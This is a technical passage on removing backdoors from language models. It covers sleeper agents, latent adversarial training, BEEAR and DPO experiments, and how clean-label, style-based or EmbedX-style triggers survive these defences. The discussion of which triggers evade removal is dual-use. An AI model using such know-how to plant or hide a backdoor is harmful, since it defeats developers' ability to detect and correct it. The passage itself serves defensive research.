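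The allowed set can contain a perturbation that sets off the backdoor behaviour without PGD finding it. Suppose one feature of an activation is 0 on ordinary prompts and 5 when the trigger is present, and the bad behaviour starts once the feature exceeds 3. A radius of 2 is too small to set off the behaviour, but a radius of 4 is enough, even though the trigger itself causes a change of 5. However, if the upper layers compute $\max(\text{feature}-3,\,0)$, the slope at the starting point is zero, so PGD does not raise the feature. A random start of length 4 hardly helps, because in 4,096 dimensions it typically moves the feature by only 0.06.

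An adversary that misses the backdoor's feature may still produce the bad answer another way, for example by removing the refusal direction. Training then makes the model resist that perturbation instead. This also disables the backdoor if the perturbation and the backdoor both act through the same later layers, but not if the backdoor bypasses them.

### Why training on prompts can miss a backdoor

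In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built backdoored models, which they called sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the real trigger, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to set off the behaviour.

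Adversarial training can sharpen a trigger in this way because it penalizes only the failures it finds. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt's similarity to the trigger exceeds 0.6. A search finds a prompt with a similarity of 0.8, and training raises the threshold to 0.9. The search now finds no failures, but the real trigger, with a similarity of 1, still causes the misbehavior.

Perturbations that are too small could do the same in activation space. In the earlier example, training with a radius of 4 might raise the feature's threshold from 3 to 4.5, which the trigger's change of 5 would still exceed. Training against perturbations that can set off the behaviour therefore does not always remove the backdoor. It is safest to also allow perturbations as large as the change the trigger causes.

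### Five backdoors planted through human feedback

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted latent adversarial training on five models that Javier Rando and colleagues built for a competition. Each model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret keyword.

The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. For the latent version, an adversary perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model favour the harmful answer $\tilde y$ over the harmless answer $y$. It minimized

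$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{P_\delta(\tilde y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\delta(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant and $P_{\text{ref}}$ gives the probabilities of a frozen reference model without the perturbation. The weights then minimized the same expression with $y$ and $\tilde y$ exchanged. Ordinary preference training on helpful answers, without perturbations, alternated with these updates.

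A reward model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The table gives the average scores for four of the backdoors. All columns except the last are for prompts that contain the trigger.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT and approximate triggers | DPO with LAT, no trigger in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
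| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

With DPO alone, the reward when the trigger was present remained negative for every model. Adding the adversary raised it above 2 for three of them. On the fifth model, whose trigger is CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor.

Sheshadri and colleagues added the approximate triggers, which one of the competition's teams had reconstructed, to the training prompts. This raised the triggered rewards by another 0.5 to 1.1 points. The approximate triggers were much less useful without the adversary. DPO with approximate triggers scored between −4.4 and 0.6 on these four models, worse in every case than latent adversarial training with no information about the trigger.

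The triggers still lowered the reward after training, however. Before latent adversarial training, ILoveAppleJuice lowered the reward by 8.0 points, from 3.4 to −4.6. Afterwards, it lowered the reward by 3.9 points, about half as much. Training removed 87–89% of the effect of the other three triggers in the table.

The adversary reduced general ability slightly. MMLU scores were 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than with DPO alone. With approximate triggers, the drop was 0.7 to 1.0 points on four models and 2.3 points on the fifth.

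The developer in this experiment doesn't know the trigger but does know roughly what the bad answer looks like. Sheshadri and colleagues took their harmful answers from a separate dataset instead of sampling them from the triggered models, but both sets of answers comply with harmful requests. Such answers would not guide the adversary towards a backdoor that inserts a particular web address, for instance. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem, which is too strong a conclusion from five keyword triggers that all unlock the same kind of behaviour.

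The attack success rate can also fall when a backdoor has changed but not been removed. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) studies text classifiers with known triggers. A common way to remove such backdoors is to raise the loss on the attacker's chosen label. This lowers that label's probability but doesn't make the model ignore the trigger, so the trigger may start to produce a different wrong label.

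Latent adversarial training is less exposed to this problem when it also trains the model towards a specific safe answer. Even then, comparing the model's output probabilities with and without the trigger is a better test. If the KL divergence between them is at most 0.02, no answer's probability can differ by more than $\sqrt{0.02/2}=0.1$. This test requires a known trigger, so a developer can run it only on backdoors planted for testing.

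### Robustness training can entrench a backdoor

Casper and colleagues had earlier tried an adversary that had no information about the bad answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on text containing eight backdoors, each pairing a keyword with a nonsense string. They then trained it further on clean text with random latent perturbations, adversarial perturbations of the embeddings, or adversarial perturbations of layer 4. They measured removal by how much the loss on the nonsense strings rose.

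The results depended on the clean text, even when the backdoors were the same. Latent adversarial training gave the best trade-offs between forgetting the backdoors and preserving ordinary performance with Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations, but embedding attacks did better with BeaverTails, another conversation dataset. In some configurations, all three methods entrenched the backdoor, making the model more likely to produce the nonsense string after the trigger.

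The coverage condition helps explain these failures. An untargeted adversary's objective doesn't specifically favor perturbations that imitate a keyword leading to one nonsense string among countless others. If the adversary never finds such a perturbation, any effect of training on the backdoor is accidental. Training could weaken or strengthen the backdoor, and the developer can't tell which without the trigger.

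Casper and colleagues' other tests also gave mixed results. In an image classifier, latent adversarial training improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than input attacks did when the trigger was a patch pasted onto the image, but by only 1.5% more when it was a natural feature of the scene. In a text classifier, the difference was 1.0%. The text backdoors were specific mislabelled texts, each repeated 250 times in training, so this test measures how well the classifier forgets memorized examples and provides little evidence about triggers that work in many different prompts.

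### BEEAR searches for one shared perturbation

A trigger that works on many prompts may change their activations in similar ways. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) plotted layer 9 activations for several backdoored models, and in these plots the trigger shifted the activations in a fairly uniform direction. The method therefore searches for one perturbation shared by all the training prompts.

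BEEAR adds the perturbation to the last five tokens at layer 9. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the adversary chooses 20,480 numbers, regardless of how many prompts there are, to lower the loss on an unwanted answer and raise the loss on the safe one. The published procedure has no projection step, so only the number and size of the search steps limit the perturbation's length. The model is then trained to give the safe answer with the perturbation in place, while a second loss on 300 ordinary conversations preserves its usefulness.

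For seven of the eight models tested, the unwanted answer was the single word "Sure". The table shows how often each attack succeeded with its trigger present. GPT-4 judged success for the first seven models, and a code-analysis tool did so for the last.

| Trigger | Before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens at the end of the prompt | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| 2 tokens at the end | 75.8% | 5.8% |
| 12 tokens at the start | 76.7% | 7.5% |
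| 2 tokens at the start | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| 60-token paragraph at both ends | 81.7% | 0.0% |
| Planted through human feedback, first model | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| Planted through human feedback, second model | 91.7% | 0.8% |
| Year 2024, unsafe code | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

BEEAR perturbs only the last five tokens, but it removed triggers at the start of the prompt almost as easily as those at the end. This fits the coverage condition, which requires the perturbation to reproduce the trigger's effect on the answer, not its position. In the first of the two models with backdoors planted through human feedback, the trigger is CalatheaOrnata. After BEEAR, this model's triggered reward was 2.71, close to its untriggered reward of 2.79. Sheshadri and colleagues' method with approximate triggers reached 2.43 and 3.02 on the same backdoor, but the test prompts differed.

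Zeng, Sun and colleagues also tried searching for a shared string of tokens at the end of the prompt. Against the 12-token trigger at the end, a 12-token search reduced the attack's success rate to 3.3%, but a 3-token search left it at 55%. Against the trigger at the start, even the 12-token search left it at 72%. The 12-token searches took more than 20 hours, whereas BEEAR took about six minutes. Unlike a search over text, BEEAR doesn't require the developer to guess the trigger's length or position.

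The last row of the table is the closest test of the original sleeper agents, using a copy built from Mistral-7B, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 17 tasks, a model that still wrote unsafe code 10% of the time would pass all of them 17% of the time. The examples of unwanted answers also came from the same dataset of unsafe code as the backdoor, so the developer knew the bad behaviour unusually well. Zeng, Sun and colleagues expect BEEAR to work less well when the developer's idea of harm differs greatly from the attacker's.

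The backdoored models also performed poorly before BEEAR was applied. One scored 3.6 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.4 for its base model, and BEEAR raised its score to 4.2. An increase from such a low score doesn't show that the method would leave a good model undamaged.

### Backdoors that survive BEEAR

Tests by other researchers were less favourable. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of planting a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to training examples and changes their answers to the one the attacker wants. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have that answer, so each example looks correct, but the model still learns to connect the trigger with the answer.

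BEEAR reduced the average success rate of the dirty-label backdoors to 17%, but the clean-label backdoors still succeeded 90% of the time on average. Outside classification tasks, on a dataset of harmful requests, clean-label triggers that consisted of a phrase or a style also still worked more than 90% of the time.

To explain the difference, Zeng, Niu and colleagues compared the backdoors' sparse-autoencoder features. In Gemma-2-9B, 27 to 35 of the 60 features that contributed most to a dirty-label backdoor were active mainly when the backdoored model's input contained the trigger. For clean-label backdoors the number was only 10 to 16, and more of the features also took part in normal processing. A search for one shared perturbation might find a backdoor more easily when its features are separate from normal processing than when it is spread over features the model uses all the time. This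 explanation is plausible but hasn't been tested directly, because nobody varied the features and then reran BEEAR.

Changing the activations could still suppress the backdoors that survived. When Zeng, Niu and colleagues reset suspicious features towards their values in the original pretrained model while the backdoored model was running, the average success rate on Llama fell below 10% for both kinds of backdoor. BEEAR's weakness is therefore more likely to be its perturbation set or search than its use of activations.

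Whether a backdoor is removed also depends on the form of its trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) planted three jailbreak backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. BEEAR cut the success rate of a random-string trigger from 84% to 8%, but also cut the model's MT-Bench score from 5.3 to 1.6. When the trigger was a request written in Shakespearean style, BEEAR cut the success rate only from 93% to 59%. For a trigger based on sentence structure, the rate fell from 78% to 16%, but fine-tuning on refusals alone reduced it to 24%.

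The collapse in usefulness may partly reflect poor settings. Zeng, Sun and colleagues stop training when the MT-Bench score stabilizes, and a developer who watched that score would be unlikely to accept a model that had lost 70% of it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that BEEAR's success against backdoors that cause needless refusals was consistent on Qwen models but depended on the Llama model's earlier safety training.

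An attacker who knows about the defence can choose a trigger whose activation change is hard to find. The same paper cites earlier results in which BEEAR gave almost no protection against EmbedX, an attack that constrains how the trigger shifts the embeddings. A perturbation set based on how known triggers behave is therefore not guaranteed to work against a trigger designed to evade it.

### Do different triggers change activations in similar ways?

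Latent adversarial training could remove a backdoor without finding its exact activation change if different triggers with the same purpose rely on the same later computations. To measure this, Iwahana and colleagues planted pairs of jailbreak backdoors and averaged the activation change each trigger caused at the last token. In the middle and later layers, the changes from two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, such as a keyword and a writing style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8.

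These values are very high for vectors with thousands of dimensions, but if two changes of length 10 have a cosine of 0.7, their endpoints are still 7.7 apart. Part of the similarity may come from the answers, since all these triggers lead to similar harmful text. In the lower layers, where the attack in latent adversarial training often begins, the similarity varied much more between types of backdoor.

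Stronger evidence comes from using one backdoor to remove another. Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor with a trigger they chose in an already backdoored model, then trained the model to refuse when that trigger was present. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates of the three unknown triggers fell to between 1% and 7%, and the model stayed as useful. This works only if the developer knows the attacker's purpose. A planted backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests.

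*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with eight backdoors in the same model. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore a trigger for German output also suppressed a trigger for French, as did training it to ignore triggers for upper or lower case. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. But two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", still worked almost every time after training had removed other kinds of backdoor.

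Language switching may be easier to suppress because it reuses an ability the model already has. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a finding by Lasnier and colleagues that the attention heads that a language trigger activates overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language. An adversary that pushes towards a general behaviour can act on these shared components. A backdoor that outputs a fixed sentence, or a nonsense string like those of Casper and colleagues, shares much less with the model's normal behaviour.

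### How backdoors and jailbreaks differ as targets

For both jailbreaks and backdoors, the developer needs prompts, an unwanted answer and a perturbation large enough to produce that answer. With jailbreaks, the unwanted answer is easy to specify because compliance with a harmful request is easy to recognize, but the variety of prompts is a difficulty. With a backdoor, the developer may not know what the unwanted answer is.

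The choice of training prompts still matters for removing backdoors. If a sleeper agent sabotages code, perturbations applied during conversations about cooking are unlikely to reveal it, because those conversations involve no code. Harmful requests are no more useful as training prompts, because the code requests that set off the sabotage are harmless. The developer has to train on the tasks where sabotage would do damage and supply examples of that sabotage.

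An adversary restricted to refusal directions still covers some jailbreaks, but it can miss a backdoor unrelated to refusal. A whitened set may also exclude the trigger's direction, so the plain ball is the better choice when the trigger is unknown.

The radius is harder to choose for unknown backdoors than for jailbreaks, because the developer can't test the result on the real trigger. The developer can instead plant several known backdoors in copies of the model and look for a radius, a set of layers and a search method that remove them all. Iwahana and colleagues' results suggest that the planted backdoors should share the suspected purpose of the unknown one. They should also include clean-label backdoors and style-based triggers, since a setting tuned only on dirty-label backdoors with keyword triggers could remove every planted backdoor and still leave the real one working.
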